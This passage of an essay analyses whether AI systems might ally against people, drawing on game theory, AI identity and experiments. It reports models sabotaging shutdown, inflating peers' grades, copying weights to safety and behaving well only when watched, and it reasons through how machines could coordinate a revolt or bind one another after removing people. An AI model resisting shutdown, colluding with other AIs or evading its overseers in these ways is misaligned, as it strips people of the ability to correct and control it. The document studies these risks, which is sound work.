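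The Spanish conquest of Mexico only partly supports the objection. In 1520 the governor of Cuba sent an army to arrest Hernán Cortés, who left the Aztec capital to fight it. The Tlaxcalans, old enemies of the Aztecs, supplied thousands of soldiers for the siege that took the capital the following year. The invaders fought each other and the local peoples did not unite, yet Spain ruled Mexico for three centuries. Tlaxcala kept some privileges, but it came under Spanish rule too. Conflict among machines might likewise fail to protect people.

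Another commenter doubts that the bargaining would start at all. Engineers can build a system that handles one request and then forgets it, so that it has no information about who is asking or what happened before. This would make it hard for the system to plot. It would also make the system a poor household robot, because it could not learn a family's routines, such as the baby waking at five.

### Three possible alliances

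Suppose people have a strength of 45, faction A has 30 and faction B has 25. They are competing for 100 units of land, and any two of them can beat the third.

| Alliance | Strength against the third party | Land, if allies share it by strength |
|---|---|---|
| People and A | 75 to 25 | People 60, A 40 |
| People and B | 70 to 30 | People 64, B 36 |
| A and B | 55 to 45 | A 55, B 45 |

A war of all machines against all people is one of three possible alliances, and it has the narrowest margin of victory.

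However the land is divided, two of the three parties can do better by making a new deal. If A and B agree to share it 55 to 45, people can offer B 60 and keep 40. A would then get nothing, so it can offer people 50, and B can respond with an offer to A. A division would be stable only if every pair already held all 100 units between them, since otherwise a pair could drop the third party and share what it held. The three pairs' holdings would then have to add up to 300 units, but they always add up to 200 because each party belongs to two pairs. Game theorists say that a game with no stable division has an empty core.

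Something else must therefore decide which alliance forms, and one candidate is custom. In *A Theory of Coalition Formation* (1961), the sociologist William Gamson proposed that allies expect shares in proportion to what they contribute. The last column of the table follows that rule. Both factions then prefer each other to people, because A gets 55 instead of 40 and B gets 45 instead of 36. People are less attractive allies because they are the strongest party and would expect the largest share, not because they are human. If A had 45 and people had 30, the same rule would bring people and B together against A.

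The preference disappears if the stronger side doesn't always win and an alliance's chance of victory instead equals its share of the total strength. A then has a 75% chance of getting 40 if it allies with people, and a 55% chance of getting about 55 if it allies with B. Both options are worth 30 on average. B can expect 25 whether it allies with people or with A. The ally that leaves its partner a larger share also adds less to the chance of winning, and the two effects cancel exactly.

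What the winners do next may matter more. Suppose again that the stronger side always wins, and that nothing binds allies after a victory. If A and B remove people, A can then turn on B and win by 30 to 25. If B helps people remove A, it then faces people at 25 to 45. B would be the next victim either way, so its best course is to leave both rivals in place. A would join B, which it could beat afterwards, but not people, who could beat it. Both A and B would therefore refuse to join people, although people would be willing to join either of them.

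The weaker party in any proposed two-party alliance won't join if it looks ahead. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin proved a more general result in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008). In their model, three parties of unequal strength leave one another alone if none is stronger than the other two combined.

For the machines to ally, A must therefore make a credible commitment to B, a promise that B has reason to believe A will keep even when A would gain by breaking it. People must make one too if they want B on their side. Similar aims would help A, because robots that all wanted gardens with paved paths would have less to fight about after they won. A common threat would also help. If people announced that they would scrap every robot in the country, B could no longer protect itself by keeping people in power.

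### Why bargains exist and why they fail

War destroys things the two sides could have shared. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational states fight anyway.

Suppose people are gone and A has a 55% chance of beating B, but the fighting would ruin 20 of the 100 units of land. A can expect 55% of the remaining 80 units, or 44, from a war, while B can expect 36. Any division that gives A more than 44 units and B more than 36 is better for both than fighting. Such a division is possible because avoiding war leaves them 20 more units to divide.

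More generally, let p be A's chance of winning and d the share that war destroys. A will accept any share of at least

p(1 − d)

and B will let A have any share up to

1 − (1 − p)(1 − d)

The gap between the two is always d, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a bargain. Opposed aims alone are therefore not enough to cause a war between A and B, or between machines and people.

Fearon identified two main reasons why rational parties might still fight. One is private information. Suppose A secretly controls the power grid and puts its chance of winning at 70%, while B, unaware of this, puts its own at 60%. A will insist on at least 56 units and B on at least 48, a total of 104, which is more than the 100 available. A could show B that it controls the grid, but B might then cut the connection. Just telling B wouldn't help, since A would have reason to claim control even if it had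 none.

The other reason is that a promise may not be credible. The two sides may also want something they can't divide, such as the country's only robot factory. But they could draw lots for it instead of fighting, if the loser could be trusted to accept the result. Powell (2006) therefore argued that disputes over indivisible prizes are really commitment problems.

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies the theory to AI systems with roughly human-level power and expects both kinds of failure. No such war has happened, and a multiple-choice test score can't be converted into a chance of winning one. Machines and people may also draw different conclusions from the same evidence, and people who think of machines as docile may not realize there is anyone to bargain with. Two factions of machines trained on similar data might agree more easily about their chances against each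 other, which would give the machine alliance a modest advantage.

Goldstein's main example of a commitment problem is a shift in power. Suppose that people and a united machine population produce 100 units a year. A war now would decide who gets this year's and next year's output, and would destroy a fifth of it, leaving 160 units. People have a 70% chance of winning now but only 5% after the next upgrade, so fighting now is worth 70% of 160, or 112 units. If they wait, the machines could give them all 100 units this year, but next year would need to offer only what people could expect from fighting then, which is 5% of 80, or 4 units. Waiting would therefore give people at most 104 units, so they are better off attacking now.

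The machines would promise people 20 units next year to prevent this, and both sides would gain. But nothing would hold the machines to that promise after the upgrade. Goldstein thinks such shifts are likely because AI systems improve quickly, sometimes in sudden jumps, and may eventually improve themselves.

A and B face the same problem. While people are in power, A can't attack B without risking an attack from people. If the alliance succeeded, that restraint would be gone, so the plan would shift power from B to A.

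A war between machines and people might also be hard to limit. States at war have sometimes spared each other's cities because each had cities to lose. Goldstein doubts that machines would have anything equivalent, since any machine might be able to fight and their data centres may stand inside human cities.

### Reading one another's code

The game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz showed in *Program Equilibrium* (2004) how agents might commit themselves by revealing their code to each other. In the prisoner's dilemma, A and B must each choose, once and at the same time, whether to honour their deal or betray it. Each does better by betraying, whatever the other does, so ordinary rational players betray, even though both would prefer mutual honesty to mutual betrayal.

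Now suppose that each faction hands the decision to a computer program, and that each program can read the other's text before it acts. A submits this one:

*If the other program is identical to this one, honour the deal. Otherwise, betray it.*

If B submits the same program, both honour the deal. If B changes a single line to cheat, the texts no longer match and A's program betrays B. Neither faction can gain by switching to another program, so honouring the deal is an equilibrium even without courts, friendship or a second meeting. The factions can have different aims as long as they submit the same text.

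Requiring identical text is fragile, because if B's program meant the same thing but had an extra comma, A's would not honour the deal. In *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019), Caspar Oesterheld proposed a more tolerant program. With a small probability, say 5%, it honours the deal outright. Otherwise it simulates the other program's response to it and copies that response. When two such programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on. The chain ends after about 20 steps on average, when one of them honours the deal outright, and each step back up the chain copies that choice.

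Household robots would need much more than a clever program. B would have to know that the program A displayed was the one in control, and that A's robots could not override it at the critical moment. If the program were a neural network, B would also have to understand it. A network can have hundreds of billions of weights, none labelled with what it does, so B may not be able to read A's intentions directly from them. B could instead run a copy of A's model and watch what it did, but A's robots might behave well whenever they suspected a test, as they might with their makers. Later tampering could also change a robot that had passed inspection.

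More intelligent machines might overcome these difficulties. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that AIs that couldn't read one another's minds might redesign themselves to be readable. But a robot readable to B might also be readable to people, who could use the same tools to find plotters or choose trustworthy allies. People can't open their own minds for inspection in return, so they would have to offer some other security, such as giving B control of part of the power supply.

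### Merging goals

The other proposed means of commitment is to stop being separate parties. *A Common-Sense Case* suggests that the AIs could build a successor whose values are a weighted sum of their own, then give it everything they have. If a is the area paved and b the area planted, the successor might try to maximise

w × (A's satisfaction with a) + (1 − w) × (B's satisfaction with b)

where w is the weight on A's goals, perhaps 30/55, or about 0.55, to reflect A's share of their combined strength.

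The result depends on how satisfaction grows with area. If each extra acre is worth as much to a faction as the one before, an acre of paving always adds 0.55 to the total and an acre of garden 0.45, so the successor paves the whole country and B gets nothing from the merger it agreed to. If each extra acre matters less than the last, the outcome can be a compromise. For example, if satisfaction equals the logarithm of the area, the successor paves 55% of the country and plants 45%. Factions that value each extra acre equally would do better to specify the borders in advance or draw lots.

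They would also have to agree on a scale for measuring satisfaction. If B persuaded A that it cared twice as much about gardens as it really did, the successor would plant more of them. Today's AI systems don't contain a neat formula for their goals, so there may be nothing to add together. Two networks could instead score each plan, and the successor could choose the one with the highest combined score, but the factions would still have to know that neither side had rigged its scores.

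The order of events is also a problem. The essay accepts that the AIs couldn't build the successor while people were still watching, so they would have to remove people first and merge afterwards. But B needs reassurance before it joins the war, and once people are gone, A has 30 to B's 25 and can refuse to merge. A footnote acknowledges that each AI might also try to sabotage the successor in its own favour, but argues that people manage to agree international treaties and superintelligent machines would surely do at least as well. They might, but treaties between states also fail when one side becomes strong enough to ignore them.

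### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, distinguishes three ways groups of AI agents can go wrong. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to act together. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate even though cooperation would have left them all better off. In collusion, agents cooperate when people don't want them to. An alliance between two machines with different aims would be collusion, and a war between them over the spoils would be conflict.

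A revolt could fail through poor coordination even if every robot wanted it. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, where cars move right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, where they move left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 trials using a series of road scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. The experimenters deliberately made the models' habits incompatible, and agents that could talk beforehand might have avoided most of the failures. Robots from different makers could still obstruct one another when they had no time to talk.

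The report gives GovSim as an example of conflict. In this test, AI agents share a fishery, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Each agent gains by taking more, but the resource collapses if they all do. The best of 15 language models kept the resource going in only 54% of runs, so being machines was not enough to make these agents cooperate reliably. But these were 2024 models and the agents had no common enemy, so the result is weak evidence of how capable machines would divide a conquered country.

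Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to decline as AI systems become more capable, but they warn that conflict and collusion may get worse. To reduce conflict, their report recommends research into how agents can establish trust and make themselves transparent to one another, but agents would need the same techniques to collude.

### Legal rights and the motive to fight

An alliance also becomes less attractive if its members have more to lose. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that current law gives a misaligned AI strong reason to fight because the AI is its owner's property. The owner may delete it or change its goals, and the state will back the owner.

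In one model, people and AIs are two players who can each attack or leave the other alone. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up with a third of what they would have got if both had held back. The numbers are illustrative, and other payoffs could produce a different game.

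One remedy is to ban needless deletion or reprogramming of AIs while still letting owners take all their labour. In one version of the model, an AI that obeys then gets 1,500, which is better than the 1,000 it would get from a war, and people get 3,500. But a small change in the payoffs can make this arrangement fail. If a one-sided attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, people have only 3,999 to divide between themselves and an obedient AI. The AI needs more than 1,000 to obey, and people need more than 3,000 to prefer exploiting it to leaving it alone, so together they need more than 4,000. The AIs would also know that people might withdraw the protection whenever it became a burden.

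Salib and Goldstein therefore favour giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue, which companies already have. A contract not to exterminate each other would be worthless, because after a breach there might be no court left to enforce it. But a court can enforce a small trade, such as an hour of computing time for a new vaccine design, and the parties can repeat such trades indefinitely. In the model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, so it takes 1,667 trades to gain more than the 5,000 from a surprise attack. Trade keeps the peace only if both sides expect it to last. If each expects the other to attack, each gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back, with or without contracts.

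People must also have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that machines could be better than people at everything and still gain by trading with them. A robot that can earn $100 an hour designing chips would gain by paying someone $10 an hour to sweep the floor. But if it could run another copy of itself for $2 an hour, it would have the copy sweep instead. Yudkowsky and Soares expect people to be too slow and weak for superhuman machines to bother including them in trade or treaties.

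In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi gives another reason why machines that own property might respect people's property. If seizing property became normal, each owner would fear being next. Machine B might therefore oppose machine A's plan to rob people because it would set a precedent for robbing B. Yudkowsky and Soares's example of the farmer is an objection to this argument, since people who see him take his hens' eggs don't fear that their own food will be taken. The argument therefore depends largely on whether machines would see people as fellow owners or the way people see hens. On episode 48 of the podcast AXRP (2026), Assadi also said that property rights make sense only for AIs whose desires persist from one context to another, and that Claude Opus 4.5 did not qualify.

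Salib and Goldstein's model treats all AIs as one player, so it can't show whether AI factions would unite. They suggest that this may be realistic, because the first AGI might exist as many copies with identical goals and leave little room for competitors. In his paper on war, Goldstein also allows for unions of different AIs and scattered guerrilla campaigns. He recommends building AIs with different architectures, and giving them rights within existing states so that they identify with those states more than with one another. He borrows an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which a man with six bullets holds off a mob of twenty because the mob can't coordinate its attack.

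In the three-party example, rights would change what each faction gained by fighting. If each party's chance of victory is proportional to its strength and war destroys a fifth of the land, people can expect 36 units from a war, A 24 and B 20. Those add up to 80 of the original 100 units, so a peaceful settlement could give every party more than it expected from fighting. People could also make a separate deal with B. If they gave B 25 units and courts to protect its title, it would have no reason to join A. But if they gave A nothing, A would still have reason to attack, and B would have to decide whether to defend people or wait to see who won.

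## Copies and shared identity

Faction A consists of 500,000 robots in 500,000 houses, though it has counted as one player so far. The robots run on the same weights, so they are more alike than any two people. Whether this likeness makes them allies depends on whether each robot treats the others as itself or as strangers with the same design.

### What an AI could mean by "I"

Pando is a grove of about 47,000 genetically identical aspens in Utah, all growing from one root system. By some estimates it is the largest single organism on Earth, though cutting down one trunk leaves the rest standing. In *The Pando Problem* (2025), the AI researcher Jan Kulveit argues that individuality in AI systems is often closer to that of plants than to that of people. A person's body and mind always travel together, but in an AI system the things that make up an individual can be separated.

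Kulveit lists several things that "I" might refer to. For the robot at number 12, four of them would work out roughly as follows.

| What "I" refers to | Others it counts as itself | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| This running instance | None | Someone shuts this robot down for good |
| The weights | All 500,000 robots of its model | The maker deletes every copy of the weights |
| The line of models | Older and newer versions as well | The maker abandons the whole line |
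| The character it plays | Any robot with the same personality | No machine plays that character any more |

One set of weights can support several characters. Kulveit imagines the weights behind Anthropic's polite assistant Claude also producing a sneaky character called Fraud. With enough data, engineers could probably also recreate a character on another company's weights. A robot that identified with its character might therefore side with another company's robot that shared that character, against a robot that had the same weights but a nastier personality.

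Kulveit's broadest option is a collective "we" of all AIs, since companies train them in similar ways on similar data. This "we" would include all million robots. He compares it to European colonisers, who together reshaped continents without a common plan. But colonisers also fought one another, as they did in Mexico, and A could still fight B.

What a robot means by "I" also affects what it counts as a grievance. If it identifies with its running instance, the two-year scrapping rule means death, and no other robot shares its identity and would help it for that reason. A robot that identifies with its weights has 499,999 other bodies and may not mind losing one. Identifying with the weights would unite A's robots, but it therefore also removes much of their reason to revolt over scrapping. They would have a different reason to revolt if the maker decided to replace the model, because that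 would threaten all of them on the same day.

The philosopher Derek Parfit examined cases like this in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagined a machine that scans a traveller on Earth, destroys his body and builds an exact replica on Mars. In another version, the scanner leaves the traveller alive on Earth but damages his heart, so that he will die within days. The traveller can talk to his replica, so they are clearly two people. Parfit argued that the traveller's prospects are still about as good as ordinary survival, because someone will have his memories, character and plans. On this view, psychological connection, which comes in degrees, is what matters, not whether the survivor is the same person.

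A robot copied an hour ago has nearly everything in common with its copy. If the two then work in different houses, they still share a character, but only one remembers the baby in its house waking at five. Derek Parfit imagined a man with a failing heart whose replica will outlive him, and argued that this is about as good for the man as ordinary survival. If Parfit is right, the survival of one robot would preserve some of what matters about the other, though less as the two drift apart. Many people reject his conclusion and think that the man is simply about to die, and a robot could take either view.

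### Training models to identify with something

Makers may be able to influence which view a robot takes. In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) took five open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, and trained versions of each to identify with its weights, its running instance, its model family, its goal or its preferences. Each version learned from 1,200 short questions and answers about what it was and what would end it. The answers contained no wishes, intentions or value judgments.

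The researchers then told each version that an identical system was running elsewhere, and asked whether that system was itself. In another test, they proposed shutting the version down and giving its work to either an identical system or an unrelated one. These are the average results across the five models.

| Version | Says the identical system is itself | Accepts replacement by an identical system | Accepts replacement by an unrelated system |
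|---|---|---|---|
| No identity training | Under 1% | 47% | 58% |
| Weights | 70% | 74% | 18% |
| Family | 39% | 74% | 28% |
| Goal | 80% | 95% | 52% |
| Preferences | 83% | 84% | 13% |
| Instance | 0% | 11% | 5% |

The first column of results is the least surprising, because the weights version was trained on a definition which said that anything with the same weights "is you", so it was partly repeating what it had learned. Its willingness to let an individual instance be replaced is better evidence, because the training didn't mention whether it should accept replacement. But the same version was 45 percentage points more likely than the untrained models to reject a plan to delete every copy of its weights.

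These versions did not become more rebellious in general. Those that identified with their family were 17 to 35 percentage points less likely than untrained models to reject changes to things other than the family. But versions that could see themselves in other systems favoured having more copies of themselves. They approved 42% to 53% of proposals to make a copy that would do no useful work, while untrained models approved 15%.

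All of these were multiple-choice answers about imaginary situations. No model had to take a risk for a copy, and Hao and Ho ran the training only once for each version. Their results still suggest that having the same weights is not enough to create shared identity. Before the training, the models almost never described an identical system as themselves, and they were slightly more willing to hand their work to a stranger than to a copy.

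### Aims that refer to oneself

Two copies can describe their goal in the same words and still be rivals if the goal is indexical, meaning that it counts as achieved only if the agent that has it achieves it. Arbel and colleagues give the example of a woman whose goal is to climb Kilimanjaro, which she doesn't achieve when her friend climbs it. A robot's aim that "nobody deletes me" is indexical because "me" refers to whichever robot has the aim, while "makers delete fewer robots" doesn't refer to any particular robot.

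Suppose two copies of Claude are trying to fix the same slow internet connection, and the computer can keep only one of them running. If both just want someone to fix the connection, neither minds which copy stays, and they can toss a coin. If each wants to fix it personally, or to go on running, only one can get what it wants. This conflict can arise even if their weights and the wording of their goals are identical, because "I" refers to a different copy in each case. Each copy may even have more to fear from the other than from a rival company's model, because the other can replace it perfectly.

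So exact copies don't necessarily share aims, in the sense of ranking possible outcomes in the same order. If all of A's robots want only to avoid their own deletion, they face the same free-rider problem as a million strangers. If they instead want fewer deletions overall, each values the others' survival as much as its own, which was enough to make joining worthwhile in the earlier calculation.

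The difference also affects deterrence. Arbel and colleagues imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, who are both happy if either gets what she wants. If Betty commits a crime, Anna will confess and take the punishment, leaving Betty free to pursue their shared goal. Arbel and colleagues conclude that the law would have to punish both. A maker would have a similar problem with robots that didn't care which of them survived. Collecting one disobedient robot for repair would not deter the others, although a threat to delete the model might.

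Some evidence suggests that current models distinguish between losing one instance and losing every copy. Palisade Research, whose experiments Arbel and colleagues describe, found that OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. It resisted less when the instructions asked it to allow "the machine" to be shut down instead of "yourself". Models that already resisted did so more often after reading that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again.

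Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models extend self-interested concern to their copies. But the added text also made the shutdown sound more final and dramatic, which might have changed the models' behaviour even if they had no concern for copies. An experiment could separate these explanations by making the warning equally dramatic in every run and changing only the number of surviving copies.

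Companies already have to make decisions that depend on what an AI identifies with. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its models, partly because of the risk that models will try to avoid shutdown. As Arbel and colleagues point out, the promise can reassure an AI only if what Anthropic preserves shares that AI's goals. The promise would do little to reassure an agent that identified with a single conversation.

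### Cooperation between identical reasoners

Copies that care only about themselves might still cooperate. Suppose the maker suspects the robots at numbers 12 and 14 of plotting and questions them separately. Each can keep quiet or inform on the other. If both keep quiet, each gets 3 points. If only one informs, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both inform, each gets 1. This is the same prisoner's dilemma that A and B faced over their deal, so the usual advice is to inform.

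The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter disagreed in a 1983 column in *Scientific American*. He argued that if two players reason perfectly from the same facts, they must reach the same conclusion. So either both cooperate or both defect, and both do better by cooperating. He called this way of thinking superrationality.

Hofstadter tried a prisoner's dilemma on twenty friends, each of whom made one choice that counted against all nineteen others. Six cooperated and fourteen defected. Each defector earned $43 and each cooperator $15. Everyone would have earned $57 if all twenty had cooperated. The friends were clever and had the same instructions, but they didn't reason identically, whereas copies of an AI might.

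The argument can also work when the match is imperfect. Let q be the probability that number 14 makes the same choice as number 12, whichever choice number 12 makes. If number 12 keeps quiet, it can expect

3q + 0(1 − q) = 3q

and if it informs, it can expect

1q + 5(1 − q) = 5 − 4q

Keeping quiet has the higher expected payoff when 3q > 5 − 4q, which is when q is above 5/7, or about 71%. If q is 90%, the expected payoff is 2.7 for keeping quiet and 1.4 for informing. If q is 60%, the payoffs are 1.8 and 2.6, respectively.

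The argument for cooperating works only if number 12's choice is evidence about number 14's. Two robots can usually agree without meeting this condition. Suppose number 12 knows that each robot of its model independently has a 90% chance of keeping quiet. Two such robots make the same choice 82% of the time, which is more than 5/7. But number 14 is 90% likely to keep quiet whatever number 12 does, so number 12 can expect 2.7 from keeping quiet and 4.6 from informing.

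Causal decision theorists reject the argument even for perfect copies. They think an agent should consider only what its choice would cause. Number 12 can't cause number 14 to keep quiet, since they are in separate rooms, and whatever number 14 does, number 12 gets more by informing. On this view, keeping quiet because it is evidence that number 14 will do the same would be like refusing to see a doctor because people who see doctors are more likely to be ill.

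One reply is that copies that cooperate get 3 each, while copies that follow the causal advice get 1. The philosopher David Lewis, who defended the causal view, thought this showed only that some situations reward irrational people. Yudkowsky and Soares, in their work on functional decision theory, reply instead that if both robots run the same computation on the same information, deciding what to do means deciding what that computation will produce. It can't produce silence in one room and a confession in the other. The causal argument requires number 12 to hold number 14's choice fixed while changing its own, which is impossible for exact copies. The dispute is about whether a rational agent should reason from that impossible case anyway.

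The reply is weaker for real robots. Numbers 12 and 14 have different memories, and language models usually choose their words partly at random, so even one instance may answer the same question differently the next time. Kulveit still thinks that similar systems could coordinate without communicating. If an AI predicts that others like it will take some action, it can treat that as evidence of what it will do itself, and so as a reason to do it.

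Kulveit suggests holding a toothpick in each hand and making the hands fight, to show how hard it is to make closely linked systems compete. Most people can only stage a fight, because neither hand's plans can be hidden from the other. But the hands share one brain, while two robots in separate houses can't see each other's plans and could surprise each other.

If robots did reason as Hofstadter suggested, a revolt would be much easier to start. In the free-rider example, a selfish robot gained 0.001 by joining and lost 10. If it treats its choice as evidence about what others will do, joining becomes worthwhile once it can expect about 10,000 more robots to join if it does. In A's population of 500,000, each of the other robots would need to be only about two percentage points more likely to join if it joins. If all of them were certain to make the same choice, each could expect to gain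 500 by joining.

They wouldn't need the credible commitment that A and B lacked, because none of them would be relying on a promise. But if they all followed causal decision theory, half a million exact copies would stay at home, each correctly predicting that the others would too. Nobody knows which way of reasoning future machines will use. The argument also gives them less reason to count on B's robots, which run on different weights, so it favours a faction of one model over a revolt of all machines.

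### Models that protected other models

In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), Potter and colleagues at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz tested whether models would protect one another without being told to. They studied eight models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and three Chinese companies. Each model worked for a fictional company on a task such as grading another AI agent or managing the files on a server. If it did the task faithfully, the company would shut the other agent down.

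The researchers also varied the model's relationship with the other agent. According to *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a later replication posted on LessWrong, company records or the model's own stored memories gave the other agent a trust score of 9.5 out of 10 for a good colleague, 5.2 for a mixed one or 2.1 for an uncooperative one.

All eight models protected the other agent in some runs. They inflated its marks, interfered with the shutdown system, moved its weights to safety, or followed instructions only when they believed people were watching. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reported some of the highest rates. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown system for a good colleague in 99.7% of trials, and Gemini 3 Pro saved another agent's weights in up to 97% of trials. Claude Haiku 4.5 instead openly refused the task and argued that the other agent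 deserved an appeal.

The models protected even uncooperative agents, but at substantially lower rates, as *From Safety Risk to Design Principle* (2026) also notes. Having a peer also made most models protect themselves more. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31% of trials with a peer present and in 1% alone. One reason Gemini 3 Flash gave for protecting itself was that the other agent would otherwise be left without a partner.

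Dawn Song, who led the research, told Kahn that her team didn't know why the models behaved this way. Possible explanations include role-playing, imitation of patterns in the training data, an overly broad idea of harm learned in safety training, and a real motive to preserve others. Google DeepMind researchers had found that models almost stopped scheming to preserve themselves when their instructions didn't stress reaching a goal. Song said her team's instructions didn't do this, so goal-focused instructions don't seem to explain her results.

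Critics quoted in Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* were less surprised. John Dickerson of Mozilla.ai pointed out that the models had learned from human writing and people tend to protect one another. Peter Wallich of the Constellation Institute thought it more accurate to say that models were "just doing weird things". Others suspected that the models had recognised that the test was artificial. Potter replied that "peer-preservation" describes an outcome and that her team had never claimed the models had a genuine motive to protect their peers.

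The replication tested five of the models and confirmed that models generally protect good colleagues more than bad ones. Some of the rates differed considerably from the published values, by more than 20 percentage points for Gemini 3 Flash. When the original researchers reran that model with their own set-up, they also got different results, perhaps because Google had changed the model. The 99.7% rate may therefore no longer describe the version people use.

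The replicators then replaced the AI colleague with a human employee who would lose a job after a bad grade. Across four models, they found no significant difference in how much the models protected the human and the AI. This is strong evidence against reading the original results as loyalty to machines, though the comparison tested only one way of telling a model about its colleague, and the two losses are not equivalent, since a person who loses a job is still alive.

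In a revolt, such robots would be more likely to side with those they had worked with than with machines in general. A harbour robot might protect the robots in its own crew, whoever made them, and ignore a distant robot with the same weights as its own. The robot at number 12 might protect the family whose baby it had looked after for two years. Past cooperation would then produce many small groups with different loyalties, and some of these groups would include people.

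### Whether models favour their own kind

Models may favour other machines in less dramatic ways. In *AI–AI bias* (2025), Laurito, Kulveit and colleagues asked language models to choose between products, scientific papers and films from short descriptions, one written by a person and the other by a language model. The models chose the option with the machine-written description more often than human judges did.

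A preference for AI-written descriptions could put people at a disadvantage if AI systems decided whose applications or products to accept. It is weaker evidence of an alliance, because a robot could prefer another robot's writing and still inform on it. The models may have chosen these descriptions for their familiar style, or because they were better in some way the human judges didn't value.

To favour its own copies, a model would need a way to recognise them. Bai and colleagues tested ten models in *Know Thyself?* (2025) and found that they rarely did better than chance at identifying their own text. The models tended to attribute text to the well-known GPT and Claude families. A robot that relied on writing style to find its copies would make many mistakes, but a serial number or a signed message from the maker would solve the problem.

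In *Extreme self-preference in language models* (2025), Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji asked models to pair words with the names of AI systems, companies and chief executives. The models linked positive words with their own names and makers much more than with competitors. This preference disappeared when the researchers used the same models through a programming interface, where they often couldn't identify themselves. When the researchers told a model that it was a competitor's, it favoured that competitor.

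The preference depended on the name the model believed was its own, not on its weights. A robot that wrongly believed it belonged to B might therefore side with B, and two real copies with different names might treat each other as rivals. This fits Hao and Ho's results, in which training models on a description of the self changed how they treated an identical system.

Long and Teplica tested cooperation more directly in *The AI in the Mirror* (2025). They had models play a game in which each player could keep its points or contribute them to a shared pot that benefited everyone. Some models learned only that the other players were AI agents, while others learned that they were playing against themselves. The second group contributed more than the first under some instructions and less under others. Hofstadter's argument would require models to cooperate reliably when they believe the other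 players are copies, and present models don't.

### Team training as a source of loyalty

Copies may also become loyal to one another because their makers train them to work together. Arbel and colleagues cite Kimi K2.5, a model that can divide a complex task among as many as 100 sub-agents. Developers can train such teams to share work well by rewarding the result of the whole team. An instance that hides a mistake or finishes its own part first at the team's expense lowers the reward. Over many tasks, training strengthens habits that help the team, such as trusting a teammate's report or abandoning one's own work to rescue a teammate's.

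Claude's comment on *The Pando Problem*, written from a person's notes, compares such instances to the two halves of a brain after surgeons have cut the main connection between them. The halves still largely cooperate because they have spent a lifetime learning to predict each other. Instances that trained together might likewise keep cooperating even after their maker assigns one to police the others.

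It may be hard to limit these habits to tasks that people approve of. Agents building a large computer program have to divide the work, keep one another informed and accept decisions that don't suit them, and so would agents planning a revolt. But being able to cooperate doesn't make agents want to, just as a football player who passes well after years of training with a team may still join a rival club for more money.

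The evidence that team training creates loyalty is indirect. The effect of past cooperation on peer-preservation is consistent with that idea, but those models had only read about working with the other agent. The replication also tested one small open model, OLMo-3-7B, after each of three stages of its later training. The total rate of peer-preservation was 16.3% after the first stage, 17.5% after the second and 15.1% after the third, though the forms it took changed. The tendency may already have come from something earlier, such as human writing about colleagues. Within the Qwen3.5 family, smaller models generally protected their peers more than larger ones did, which would be unexpected if the tendency came mainly from advanced teamwork.

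A more direct test would start with two copies of one model. Researchers could train one copy on tasks done alone and the other on similar tasks done in teams, then ask each to report a colleague's misconduct. They could also vary the team's members. If the model became loyal only to teammates with its own weights, team training would help unite A's robots. If it became equally loyal to people and other makers' robots, a maker could use mixed teams to divide A, and a robot asked to join a revolt would have colleagues on both sides.

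## Hive minds and populations of individuals

The 400,000 robots that stopped work one morning could have been separate agents or a single hive mind. In a hive mind, many bodies or processes make decisions as one.

The difference between a hive mind and a population of individuals matters because free riding and broken promises are problems between agents that decide separately. A hive mind with a single controller wouldn't have them. Several ways of acting together fall between complete independence and a single controller, and most of them look like a hive mind from outside but aren't one.

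### Independent agents that act alike

Instances of one model often do the same thing without consulting one another. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 30 agents came online together to build a game. Each could name its own working copy of the code, and 18 chose "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop, several agents in separate runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", although nobody had suggested a subject.

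Such agents could easily start a parallel rebellion, but they might get in one another's way. In another experiment, agents shared a job queue with limited capacity and had no means of coordinating. They flooded it with programs that checked for an opening 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117. Similarly, half a million escaped robots might all head for the same charging depot, whereas a hive mind would send some of its bodies elsewhere.

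Agents that are alike don't always cooperate. Hofstadter expected identical reasoners to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, but when Anthropic's agents played a repeated version and could talk to each other, they settled on the same strategy and all defected at the same time, which lowered everyone's reward.

### Agents that follow the majority

Agents may also copy what others are doing. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia tested this with groups of up to 1,000 agents in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2026). The ten models they tested came from the GPT, Claude and Llama families and dated from 2023 and 2024, so they are now old.

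Half the agents in a group started with one meaningless option, such as the letter k, and half with another, such as z. The researchers then picked one agent at a time, showed it a list of all the others' choices and asked which option it wanted to support. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds, no reward for agreeing and no instruction to agree. In groups of 50, where each agent chose about ten times, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus reached unanimity in every run. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never did.

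The chance that an agent chose a given option roughly followed the formula

P(m) = ½[1 + tanh(βm)]

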